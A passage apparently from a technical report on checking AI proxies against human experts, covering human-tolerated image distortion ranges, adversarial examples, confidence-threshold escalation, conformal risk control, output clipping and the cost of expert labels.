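| Bayesian optimisation | 0.088 | −0.2 | 175.7° | 7.1% |

A tester who relied on the grid would have accepted a bound of 6%, which is false if the second search's measurement is accurate. When each digit was searched separately, the algorithm found the highest error for the digit 2.

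Chance could account for part of the rise to 7.1%. Gopakumar and colleagues don't report how many images they used to measure each error rate. If they used 1,000 new images each time and the true rate were 5% at every distortion, the highest of 400 measurements would be about 7%. With 50,000 images, the highest would be about 5.3%.

Both of the worst distortions lie on the edge of the tested range, at a vertical shear of −0.2, so the error may be higher just beyond it. The researchers chose that edge and tested no human readers. The range of shear is probably too narrow, since people can probably read digits that slant more than this. The range of rotation may be too wide, because most people would read an upside-down 6 as a 9, but the network's answer counts as correct only if it is 6. Leaving out the 9s would not solve this for a post office, which has to read both digits.

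### Defining the range by what people can read

Let h(x) be the error rate of human readers at distortion x, and f(x) the network's error rate, as before. The digit question then becomes a bound of the form

f(x) ≤ b for every x with h(x) ≤ c,

where c is the highest human error rate at which a digit still counts as readable. The choice of c can decide the result. Suppose people misread 1% of digits at a shear of 0.3 and 4% at 0.5, while the network misreads 8% and 15%. With b = 10%, the network passes if c is 2% and fails if c is 5%. A vendor who could choose c after the test could make almost any network pass, so c has to be fixed in advance along with b.

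Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured such a range for photographs. They needed a common scale, because the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark photograph and hide one in a bright photograph. Their scale uses VIF, a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives a change:

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF.

Δᵥ is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. A value near 1 means almost nothing of the original remains.

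Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people recruited online a series of photographs, each for a fifth of a second, and asked whether each one showed a car. They tested eight kinds of image change, including blur, frost and JPEG compression, and had five people judge each of 1,000 altered images per kind. They then sorted the answers by Δᵥ and found the point at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. The human-tolerated range is everything below that point.

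On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the limit was 0.98 for blur but only 0.48 for random colour changes. For JPEG compression, it was 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. A firm therefore can't apply a limit measured on one kind of image to another.

The limit also depends on how many answers the experiment collects and how long people see each image. If the 5,000 answers for one kind of change fall evenly into 20 groups and people are normally right 95% of the time, the test can detect a drop as small as about 2.3 percentage points. With ten times as many answers it would detect 0.7 points, so the measured range would probably shrink even though people's eyesight had not changed. A fixed limit on human error, like c above, avoids this dependence on sample size. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans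 and neural networks* found that people trade accuracy for speed when images are blurred, noisy or altered in colour. A postal clerk who can study an envelope for several seconds may read digits that nobody could read in a fifth of a second.

### Tests of models within the human range

Hu and colleagues derived two requirements from these limits. Correctness-preservation requires a model to be at least as accurate on altered images within the human-tolerated range as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires it to give altered images the same labels as the originals at least as often as it does when the changes are very slight. Checking the second takes no expert labels. Both requirements are averages over the range, so neither limits the worst case.

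None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but that result means little for the ImageNet models. One of them, ResNet50, correctly classified 99.5% of the original images and 99.1% of the noisy versions. Given the margin of error, passing would have required its accuracy to be about one percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, which would exceed 100%. The failures on CIFAR-10 are more informative. One model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under changes in contrast that people tolerated.

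Some of the same researchers later covered the whole scale from no change to complete distortion. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, collected about 70,000 answers on distorted images from 7,718 people, who chose among 16 categories. They compared people with each model using the index

1 − (average human lead)/(average human accuracy),

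in which the human lead counts as zero wherever the model is ahead. If people are right 80% of the time on average and their lead averages 8 points, the index is 0.90. Because of the zero, a model can't make up for poor results under mild noise by beating people under extreme noise.

No model matched human accuracy over the full scale, and the gap was largest for blur. Under one kind of noise, though, three models were more accurate than people once Δᵥ passed 0.85. The type of noise hardly affected people's performance, but many models did worse with Gaussian noise than with uniform noise, even though most people can't tell the two apart. A test with only uniform noise would have overstated how closely those models match people.

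Neither study can supply the range for the digit experiment, because VIF doesn't apply to geometric changes such as shear and rotation. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use a scale that could, since it depends only on people's accuracy:

Δ = (l_d − l_u)/s_u.

Here l_d and l_u are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, converted to log-odds, and s_u is the standard deviation between people on undistorted images. If people are right 95% of the time on clear images and 80% on blurred ones, and s_u is 0.5, the score is about −3.1. A rotation that lowered their accuracy by the same amount would get the same score.

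They applied this to 65 combinations of distortion and strength and sorted the scores into four groups. The most extreme group contained exactly the combinations on which people did no better than chance. That cutoff is too generous to use as a bound, because with 16 categories a person who is right 20% of the time is well above chance but can hardly be said to recognise the object.

For digits, a tester could simply show people the distorted images. Combining eleven values of each of the two shears with 36 rotations makes 4,356 distortions, and 100 readings of each would take 435,600 answers, about six times as many as Shen and colleagues collected on distorted images. Methods for mapping a region with few tests could reduce that number, because most of the answers are needed for distortions near the edge of the readable range.

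### Comparisons since 2025

More recent models compare much better with people. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) suspected that older tests had become too easy, since models now learn from images from across the web, many of them already blurred or noisy. They designed six distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as pasting patches of other images over the object or cutting the image into bent vertical strips. They tested 58 models, along with 19 students who had two and a half seconds to look at each image in a laboratory.

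The best models matched the best person on three distortions and did much better on the other three, including the pasted patches. People still beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical strips. The comparison uses the best model for each distortion, whereas a post office would have to choose one model for all its mail.

A model can match people's accuracy and still misread images that people read correctly. Li and colleagues measured error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether two readers are right or wrong about the same images, and found values from 0 to 0.4 between people and models. Suppose a person and a model each read 900 of 1,000 images correctly. The model misreads 54 of the images that the person reads correctly if kappa is 0.4, and 90 if kappa is 0. The 2018 question is about exactly those images, and comparing accuracy alone would show no difference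 between the person and the model.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues likewise found that people's errors resemble each other more than they resemble any model's. Models that connect images with text were the most consistently similar to people across mild and severe distortions. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) traces the difference between people and models to the early stages of seeing, so it may not come from the time people have to think about an image.

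Average accuracy can also hide a complete failure on some inputs. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four commercial models on the direction of symbols in eye charts. Overall accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%. On a chart where every symbol pointed up, Claude and Gemini in their fast modes were right essentially 0% of the time. Asking again would not have exposed the problem, because Gemini repeated its answers 96% of the time but was right on only 43% of symbols.

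### Changes that people don't notice

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a model misread it. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of a network that reads CT scans, notes that such attacks succeed almost every time, even against leading networks. If people don't notice the change, the altered image is clearly within the human range. Hu and colleagues' tests would still miss it, because the tests set the strength of blur or frost at random, whereas an attacker chooses the change to each pixel to suit the network.

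Testers usually limit how much an attack may change each pixel. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network that was then the most robust to such attacks. It misclassified 6.3% of the original images and 26.3% of the attacked ones.

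The researchers then examined the 2,629 attacked images that the network had misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them, and the team judged that 727 no longer matched their labels. In some of these, a horse now looked like another animal to people too. Without those 727 images, the network's error rate falls to 20.5%. The estimated human error rate falls from 9.5% to 3.5%, assuming people would correctly classify every image that the network did. Three readers from one laboratory is a small sample, but the result is enough to show that a small change in pixels can stop people from recognizing what an image originally showed.

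Whether a bound should cover such attacks depends on whether anyone is likely to attempt them. A post office may accept a bound that excludes these attacks, because dirt and bad handwriting are unlikely to produce the exact pattern that fools a network. A bank that reads cheques can't, because a forger has a reason to look for that pattern.

### Images that only the model can read

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), researchers hid all but 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images. People named the object correctly 19.2% of the time, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, while networks still classified the images very accurately. These images fall outside the range under the 2018 definition, so the bound does not limit what the network does with them.

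A bank clerk who can't read an amount returns the cheque, but a network that must choose among ten digits always gives one. Experiments comparing people with networks rarely show this difference because they make people choose a category too. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* lists such closed sets of answers among the weaknesses in claims that machines match people. A bank's limit on how far the network may depart from the clerk should treat "unreadable" as one of the clerk's possible decisions, and any amount the network gives for such a cheque as a departure.

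The network's answer may still be correct. If the bank can check the true amount, it could use that amount as the gold standard and accept readings that no clerk could make. The bank would need to test the network on its own cheques, because the network may rely on cues that exist only in its training images. On CIFAR-10, for example, a few blue pixels suggest an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

An image model's consistency is not evidence that it reads images well. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images that someone has changed heavily while the model's answer stays the same. If people can no longer recognise the object, a model that keeps its answer is departing from human judgement. A test that checks only whether predictions stay the same would still count this as a success if it allowed too wide a range of image changes.

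### Inputs outside the tested range

A model can do well across the whole tested range and still fail on a kind of input that the tests left out. One large network in Li and colleagues' study correctly classified 99.8% of undistorted images and 88.2% of those with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, but only 24.6% of those with pasted patches. After training on the six distortions, it reached 67.4% on the patched images, so they must still have contained much of the information it needed. A postmark across a ZIP code would be a similar case for the digit network, because shear and rotation don't cover any part of a digit.

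Tests of a proxy can also leave out undistorted images on which it fails. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests ten leading vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, on clear pictures of objects that lack an essential part. When the part was present, GPT-5.2 recognised it 93.2% of the time. When it was absent, no model correctly reported this in more than about 75% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 44.1%. Tests with blur and noise would not reveal this weakness to an inspector who used such a model to look for missing bolts.

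One remedy is to send every image outside the tested range to a person, but this requires a way to recognise those images. *DistortBench* (2026) reports that a majority vote of three people identified over-smoothed images 83.3% of the time, while the models averaged 26.2%, though the human figure comes from only a few images.

Models also predict poorly how much a distortion will affect them. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) showed models sample questions and asked them to predict their own accuracy. For counting, 22 of 27 open models predicted nearly the same accuracy with 21 to 50 objects as with one to three, although their actual accuracy fell. Under blur, most predicted too large a drop. If a post office let such a model decide which envelopes to pass to a clerk, the clerk would receive some that the model could have read and would never see some that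 it had misread.

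## Keeping released decisions within a bound by sampling and expert review

To check a digit-reading proxy, a post office can draw envelopes at random, ask a clerk to read them, and count how often the clerk and the proxy disagree. From that count, it can calculate an upper bound on the disagreement rate over all the mail, without relying on the proxy's own estimate of its weaknesses or knowing how the proxy works inside. It can also use the clerk's readings to determine which of the proxy's readings are safe to release without review.

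### What a random sample of labels proves

If the proxy and the clerk disagree on a share p of all envelopes, the chance that n random envelopes contain no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5% and n = 59, this chance is 4.8%, and it is lower for any larger p. So 59 agreements in a row support the claim that the disagreement rate is under 5% with 95% confidence. Supporting a bound of 1% requires 299 agreements in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the number of labels needed is 3 divided by the bound.

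Most samples contain some disagreements. If there are k of them among n labels, the exact upper limit on the rate is the largest p for which

P(Bin(n, p) ≤ k) ≥ 0.05,

where Bin(n, p) is the number of disagreements in n random cases when the true rate is p. A single disagreement among 59 labels raises the limit from just under 5% to 7.8%. The table shows how many labels support each claim when the sample contains a few disagreements.

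| Disagreements | Labels for "under 5%" | Labels for "under 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

A good proxy is more likely to pass a test that uses a larger sample and allows some disagreements. If its true disagreement rate is 2%, it passes a test with 59 labels and no disagreements allowed only 30% of the time, but it passes a test with 208 labels and up to five disagreements allowed 76% of the time. The tester has to choose the test before seeing any labels, and repeating a failed test with new labels gives the proxy extra chances to pass. With three attempts at the 59-label test, a proxy whose true disagreement rate is 5% would pass at least once nearly 14% of the time.

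For numerical decisions, a disagreement can mean any difference above a tolerance, such as 0.3 percentage points of zinc.

### Releasing only the confident decisions

A proxy that disagrees with the clerk on 8% of all envelopes can't meet a 5% bound, but it may be much more reliable on the envelopes it reads with high confidence. Under selective release, the proxy decides a case only if its confidence score c(x) reaches a threshold λ. It escalates every other case, which means sending it to a human expert. The bound then applies to the released decisions:

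P(A(x) ≠ a(x) | c(x) ≥ λ) ≤ α.

Texas also sends low-confidence essays to human readers, but its cut-off fixes the amount of human work and not the error rate.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose the threshold so that the bound holds with a stated confidence. Their proxies are language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer, and the gold standard is the majority choice of human annotators. The method works as follows:

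1. Collect human labels for a random calibration set. The experiment on summaries used 500.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999. Count the calibration cases that the proxy would release and the disagreements among them, and calculate the exact upper limit on the disagreement rate.
3. If the limit is at most α, lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

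The next table gives an invented example with 500 labels, an α of 10% and 90% confidence.

| Threshold | Cases released | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 15 | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 34 | 8.5% | 10.6% |

The method chooses 0.90, and the proxy decides half of the cases. At 0.80, the observed rate is still below 10%, but the labels can't rule out a true rate above 10%.

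Trying many thresholds on the same labels normally increases the risk that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this because no threshold that breaks the bound can pass unless the highest such threshold passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement. They randomly divided the data into calibration and test sets 1,000 times. The first of three models, a small one, judged each pair of summaries and passed it to a stronger model if its confidence was too low. Together, the models decided 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of the runs, in line with the guaranteed rate of 90%. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the lowest confidence threshold at which the observed disagreement was below 10%, without calculating an upper limit on disagreement. It decided a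 similar share of the pairs, 57.7%, but met the target in only 47.5% of the runs.

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but few cases can be released if the score is poor. On one chat benchmark, the probability that GPT-4 Turbo assigned to its own answer differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by 21.7 percentage points on average. To get a better score, Jung and colleagues showed the model a few choices made by each of five annotators, asked it to predict how each would judge the new pair, and averaged the predictions. This reduced the gap to 9.5 points.

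### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

Conformal methods also calibrate a proxy on expert labels, and they work for numbers as well as categories. *Uncertainty aware design space modeling*, a study of high-strength bainitic steels, sets out the basic version, split conformal prediction. In the zinc example, the metallurgist would answer 99 new briefs, and her employer would sort the 99 absolute differences between her answers and the proxy's. If the ninetieth smallest difference were 0.4 percentage points, the proxy would report its answer to the next brief plus or minus 0.4, and this interval would contain her answer with a probability of at least 90%.

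This requires only that the new brief comes from the same source as the other 99. When all 100 differences are sorted, the new one is then equally likely to fall in any position, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, because the order in which they arrive carries no information. If the proxy also gives an uncertainty score, the employer can divide each difference by that score before sorting, which makes the intervals wider where the score is higher.

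The steel researchers used intervals to avoid discarding good alloys too early. *Uncertainty aware design space modeling for sample efficiency in material design* (2025) reports that only 2% of the candidates were predicted to meet all the modelled requirements for the isothermal process. When the researchers also kept those that might meet them according to the 90% intervals, 20% remained. A firm deciding which answers to release would instead use the intervals to hold back uncertain answers, escalating any brief with a wide interval.

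Conformal risk control applies the same reasoning to losses other than missing an interval. It can set a release threshold in four steps:

1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises when the threshold rises. For example, count 1 if the proxy releases a wrong decision, and 0 if it releases a right one or escalates the case.
2. For each threshold, add up the losses on n labelled cases.
3. Add 1 to the total, as if one more case had gone as badly as possible, and divide by n + 1.
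4. Use the lowest threshold at which the result is at most α.

With 499 labels and an α of 5%, the chosen threshold can allow up to 24 wrong releases, since (24 + 1)/500 is 5%. The added 1 counts the next case, whose outcome is still unknown, as a wrong release. If that case is exchangeable with the others, the chance that it will be a wrong release is at most 5%.

This guarantee is weaker than the one in *Trust or Escalate*. It holds only on average over the calibration sets the firm might have drawn, so a firm with an unlucky set can have a rate above 5%. The 5% is also a share of all cases, including those the proxy escalates. If the proxy releases a fifth of the cases and 5% of all cases are wrong releases, a quarter of the decisions it releases are wrong.

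### Choosing among many release rules

Some AI systems have several settings to calibrate. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies a workflow in which one model writes an answer, a second model scores it from 0 to 1 and comments on it, and the first model revises it. A release rule consists of a score threshold and a limit on the number of rounds. The workflow releases the first answer that reaches the threshold within the limit, and otherwise escalates the task. Three thresholds and limits of one to ten rounds give 30 rules.

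The rules have no reliable order from safest to riskiest. Cho and Sun construct an example in which the error rate is 0 with one round, 1/2 with two and 1/3 with three. They therefore test all the rules and correct for the number of tests.

To label a pilot task, the workflow runs with a randomly chosen threshold until an answer passes or the rounds run out. An expert judges any answer that passes, and that judgment is the label. If the answer passed in round three, the label counts for every limit of three or more rounds at that threshold, because the workflow would release the same answer under any of those limits.

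Suppose a rule would release R of the labelled answers and the expert rejected B of them. The test calculates

p = P(Bin(R, α) ≤ B),

the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were α. With an α of 5%, three errors in 200 answers give a p of 0.009. That would be convincing for a single rule, but with 30 rules one of them might do this well by luck.

Cho and Sun allow a total risk of 10% that any bad rule is approved, and they divide this risk among the rules before collecting labels. A third of it goes to the three ten-round rules, which release the most answers at their thresholds. Each of these initially needs a p of at most 0.011, so it could pass with three errors in 200. The other 27 rules share the rest, and each initially needs a p of at most 0.0025. When a rule passes, the remaining rules divide its share of the risk, which makes their tests a little easier. The method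 picks the approved rule that released the largest share of the pilot tasks. If no rule passes, experts handle everything.

### The financial case study

Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about company reports, many of which require finding figures in several tables and calculating with them. A small model, gpt-5.4-mini, wrote the answers and a stronger one, gpt-6-luna, checked them. The share of correct answers rose from 53.60% after the first round to 88.65% after the tenth, but even then releasing every answer would have exceeded the 5% limit on errors.

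High scores from the checking model were also an unsafe basis for releasing answers. A rule that required five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 released answers to 76.90% of the test questions, with an error rate of 5.72%. Requiring three consecutive perfect scores kept errors down, but only 1.30% of the answers were released.

With 1,000 expert labels, the calibrated method automated 2.50% of the questions on average over 30 repetitions. With 5,000 labels it automated 24.17%. The error rate among released answers stayed at about 1.20%.

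In each repetition, the method either approved a rule or escalated every question, and these averages combine the two outcomes. With 1,000 labels, it approved a rule in only three of the 30 repetitions. With 5,000 labels, it approved the same rule in 29. That rule requires one perfect score within ten rounds and releases 25% of the test questions. The error rate is steady because the repetitions tested one rule on the same 1,000 questions. The rule made three errors in 250 released answers, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.1%.

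Searching among rules accounted for much of the need for labels. The workflow gave far fewer perfect scores than scores of 0.90 or 0.95, so only about 120 of the first 1,000 labels concerned the rule that eventually passed. With so few labels, one error could block approval. A firm that had chosen this rule in advance and tested nothing else could have used far fewer labels overall. If the rule's true error rate is 1.2%, 200 labels on its released answers would lead to approval about 96% of the time, with the same 5% limit and 10% risk. The firm would need to run about 800 questions through the workflow to get 200 released answers, but its experts would judge only those 200.

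On 1,676 especially hard questions, the method approved no rule under the 5% limit, even with 800 labels. Yet the strictest ten-round rule had an error rate of 1.48% on the calibration questions. When Cho and Sun relaxed the limit to 10%, the method approved that rule in 22 of 30 repetitions. Under the 5% limit, experts kept all the hard questions because there was too little evidence to approve a rule, even though the answers were probably good enough.

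The study used corrected benchmark answers in place of live experts and removed 377 questions whose answers could not be established from the source reports. A firm's own analysts would meet such questions and might disagree about them.

### How few labels can be enough

Cho and Sun also prove a lower limit on the number of expert labels, whatever the method. Let Δ be the gap between the permitted error rate and the true error rate of a rule good enough to use. Let δ be the accepted risk of choosing a rule that breaks the limit, and η the accepted risk of failing to automate as much as planned. The number of labels must be at least of the order

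(ln(1/δ) + ln(1/η))/Δ².

Halving the gap between the limit and a good rule's true error rate roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. With a 5% limit and both risks at 10%, the formula in the paper's proof gives a minimum of 360 labels if the true error rate is 3%, and 1,560 if it is 4%. The paper's method needs more than this minimum. In a simulation with a 10% limit, it needed 600 labels when the gap was five percentage points and 16,300 when the gap was one.

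Running the AI system more often can't replace these labels. Its records show how often answers pass the checking model, but two systems with identical records can have different error rates. Choosing more carefully which answers to label doesn't remove the minimum number of labels either, because the proof already covers such choices. A firm can reduce the number it needs by improving the answers, which widens the gap between their error rate and the limit, or by accepting a looser limit.

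### Learning from escalated cases

Every escalated case produces an expert decision. *Trust or Escalate* and Cho and Sun's method use that decision only to settle the case. A proxy that also learned from it could handle more of the later cases alone, but a threshold calibrated on the old proxy might not suit the new one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, propose a system called CARE that learns and recalibrates together. It makes yes-or-no decisions and has four parts:

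- Rectification corrects the AI model's predictions. A Gaussian process learns the gap between the model and the human reviewer, so an answer on one case also changes the predictions on similar cases.
- Calibration checks the corrected model against earlier human answers. CARE trains several versions, each without one portion of the labels, so every label can help with both training and checking. It also gives the labels different weights, to allow for the way it selected those cases.
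- Escalation sends a case to the reviewer if the model's confidence is below a threshold. The threshold varies from case to case and is higher where the versions disagree.
- Active acquisition asks the reviewer about cases whose answers would teach the model most.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their method, CARE, keeps the probability of a wrong final decision at each step within a chosen limit, whether the model or the reviewer makes the decision. In tests on driving, hate speech, workplace hazards and instructions to robots, CARE needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods they compared it with. On workplace videos, with a 5% limit on errors, it referred 21.7% of cases to a human, compared with 57.1% for a method that calibrated a fixed model, as *Trust or Escalate* does.

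CARE escalated fewer cases as it learned. In the driving test, it had to predict whether a car would come dangerously close to a collision in each of 10,000 scenes. It escalated 43.8% of the first 1,000 scenes and 25.6% of the last 1,000. Over the same period, the corrected model's error rate before any human review fell from 13.1% to 8.6%.

CARE limits the error rate across all cases and counts all of the reviewer's decisions as correct. The error rate is therefore higher among the cases the model decided alone.

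| Test, with a 5% limit | Cases sent to reviewer | Errors among all cases | Errors among the model's own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace hazards | 21.7% | 3.79% | 4.8% |
| Driving | 26.6% | 4.36% | 5.9% |
| Robot instructions | 50.8% | 4.76% | 9.7% |

A person affected by one of the model's decisions about robot instructions would face an error rate nearly twice the stated 5%. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee still holds, but it differs from Cho and Sun's, which limits errors only among released answers.

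The proof assumes that the reviewer is always right. If she were wrong on a tenth of the driving scenes she receives, that would add about 2.7 percentage points to the 4.36%, for a total of 7.0%. She may well make more mistakes than average on these scenes, because CARE tends to send her the harder ones. CARE would also train on her mistakes. The experiments could not test this because they used stored reference labels instead of a reviewer. In the driving test, these labels came from a more detailed simulator.

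The proof also assumes that the cases are drawn independently from one unchanging source. The experiments use approximations to save computing time, so the proof doesn't exactly apply to them. Across eight hate-speech detectors, CARE's average error ranged from 3.71% to 5.31%, against a limit of 5%.

### Clipping the output to an expert's range

An expert can also restrict a proxy by setting a range for its output, without reviewing individual decisions. The system replaces any output outside the range with the nearest end of the range, which engineers call clipping. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) gives the example of a petrol station whose software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager, who knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80, caps the price at $5.00.

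Unlike a random sample, a range can limit the size of every error. If the metallurgist's own zinc values always lie between 5% and 8%, clipping the proxy to that range keeps every deviation within 3 percentage points. That range is too wide to guarantee a bound of 0.3 points. To do that, she would have to give a range only 0.3 points wide for each brief, which would mean doing most of the proxy's work herself.

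Chen and colleagues prove that clipping never makes a decision worse if the range contains the best decision and losses don't fall as one moves away from it. Suppose the proxy recommends 9% zinc and the best value is 6.2%. Clipping to the range's upper limit of 8% reduces the error from 2.8 percentage points to 1.8. Clipping can do harm if the range excludes the best value. If the best value is 8.3% and the proxy recommends 8.4%, clipping to 8% increases the error from 0.1 points to 0.3. An expert can avoid this harm by choosing a very wide range, but then clipping will rarely change a recommendation.

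Clipping also becomes less useful if the algorithm approaches the best decision as it gets more data. In one of their examples, an algorithm estimates a quantity by averaging n measurements, each with variance σ², and an expert sets an upper limit without using those data. The limit improves the estimate if, when it is too low, its mean squared shortfall is at most σ²/(2n). With a σ of 1, this allows a typical shortfall of 0.1 for 50 measurements and 0.01 for 5,000, so the expert must be ten times as precise to meet this condition with a hundred times as much data.

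More data will not correct an algorithm that has the wrong target, and Chen and colleagues analyse three such cases. In the first, a firm's pricing software does not account for a competitor. If the two firms' past prices moved together, the software underestimates the sales the firm would lose by charging more, so it sets the price too high. Matching the competitor's lower price then increases revenue, unless the competitor is charging far less than the normal competitive price.

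The model may also have the wrong form, as when demand falls along a curve but the software fits a straight line. An analyst can find the trial price that earned the most and restrict the software to the range between the trial prices on either side of it. With enough observations at each price, this range contains the best price, so clipping can't hurt, but it may not help. In the example that Chen and colleagues plot, the best price is 4 and the analyst's range runs from 4 to 6. The fitted line gives a price of about 5.05, which is already inside the range, so clipping doesn't correct it.

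The third case is contaminated data. If a tenth of the entries in the metallurgist's logbook overstate the zinc content by 2 percentage points, a linear model trained on them will make predictions that are 0.2 points too high, however long the logbook is. A cap set by the metallurgist can help even if it is slightly too low. If the highest correct value for any brief is 7.1%, any cap of at least 6.9% leaves every prediction at least as accurate as before.

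Clipping and sampling can be used together. A sample of labels limits how often the proxy is outside the tolerance, and clipping the proxy's output to a range limits how far outside it can be.

### Badly served groups and changing cases

As with any bound on a share of cases, the permitted errors can all fall on one group. Under a 5% limit, the proxy can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the released cases.

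The driving test shows a milder form of the problem. Zhang and colleagues divided the scenes into six kinds. The method that calibrated a fixed model had an overall error rate of 3.2%, but its error rate exceeded 5% on two kinds. In both, the simpler simulator predicted no collision, which probably gave the method little basis for escalating. CARE's average error was between 3.0% and 4.5% on each of the six kinds, although its proof covers only the average over all scenes.

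A separate guarantee for each group requires many more labels. With six groups, showing with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is under 5% in every group takes 94 labels per group, or 564 in total, with no disagreements among them. Showing the same for the overall rate takes 59. The tester also has to know which groups to check.

The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of cases changes. Suppose a proxy is wrong on 1% of the common alloy briefs it releases and 20% of the unusual ones. If unusual briefs make up 5% of the released cases, the error rate is just under 2%. If their share rises to 30%, the same proxy has an error rate of 6.7%.

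In materials design, the mix of cases often changes because researchers are looking for something new. The steel researchers had transformation times for only 55 materials, and they tested their models on alloys that were not in the training data. The 90% intervals contained 91% of the measured times on average, but the share varied between test rounds with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The researchers sensibly widened the intervals for alloys unlike the training examples, but the conformal guarantee doesn't ensure that the extra width is enough.

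A change to the model also ends the guarantee, unless the method recalibrates as CARE does. Cho and Sun's result covers only the two models the firm tested, with the same instructions and settings. If a supplier updates either model, the firm needs new labels, just as it would need to audit a model's top picks again after retraining.

A firm can detect such changes by continuing to send a random share of released cases to an expert. Suppose a post office has a clerk check 59 released readings a month and investigates if three or more are wrong. A proxy with a 1% error rate would trigger an investigation in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 10%, the check would have about a 94% chance of catching the change in the first full month, but the post office would already have sent out that month's misread mail.

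## Why gold-standard labels are scarce and what can replace them

A post office can easily check 59 envelopes a month because a clerk reads a ZIP code in seconds. Checking that many cases is much harder when each label requires getting a specialist's judgement, casting an alloy or following up for years.

### What makes a label expensive

Doctors' notes are full of shorthand that only clinicians can read reliably. To turn the notes into data, a clinician has to mark each symptom, drug and procedure and match it to one of more than 400,000 medical concepts. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) paid 18 clinicians $20 an hour to do this for about eight hours each, or roughly $2,900 in all. Each clinician labelled the same six passages, which contained 784 concepts. Most were still in medical school, so senior specialists would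 presumably cost more. In the part of the study that tested suggested labels, clinicians who worked without suggestions found and correctly labelled only about 76% of the concepts.

Some experts are available only once. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on the decisions of European executives, notes that adding newer models later becomes infeasible as the organisation loses access to the original evaluators. Replacing them with a new group would give different numbers.

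Other labels are slow to obtain because the outcome takes time to appear. In the Swedish mammography trial, researchers had to follow women for up to two years to learn which cancers the screening had missed, and more money would not have shortened the wait. These cancers were also rare, at 1.76 per 1,000 women in the control group, so a random sample would have to cover about 33,500 women to include 59 such cancers.

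Experts are inconsistent, which further multiplies the number of labels a test needs. If a tester takes the majority of three opinions on each case, a test with 59 cases needs 177 labels.

Large image collections rely on cheaper labels, some of which are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels and asked online workers to check them.

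| Image collection | Wrong labels confirmed, as a share of the test images |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 5.83% |

The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the labels the software did not flag. As with the mislabelled semimetals, a perfect classifier could appear to break a 5% bound on ImageNet.

### Combining several fallible annotators

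A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to give more weight to the reliable ones without knowing any true answers. Their method works as follows:

1. Start with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as true and estimate how often each annotator gives each label for each true class.
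3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each class for every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Step 3 uses the formula

P(class k | labels) ∝ pₖ × Πⱼ πⱼ(ℓⱼ | k),

where pₖ is the share of cases in class k and πⱼ(ℓⱼ | k) is the rate at which annotator j gives the label ℓⱼ to cases of that class. Multiplying the rates assumes that the annotators make their mistakes independently.

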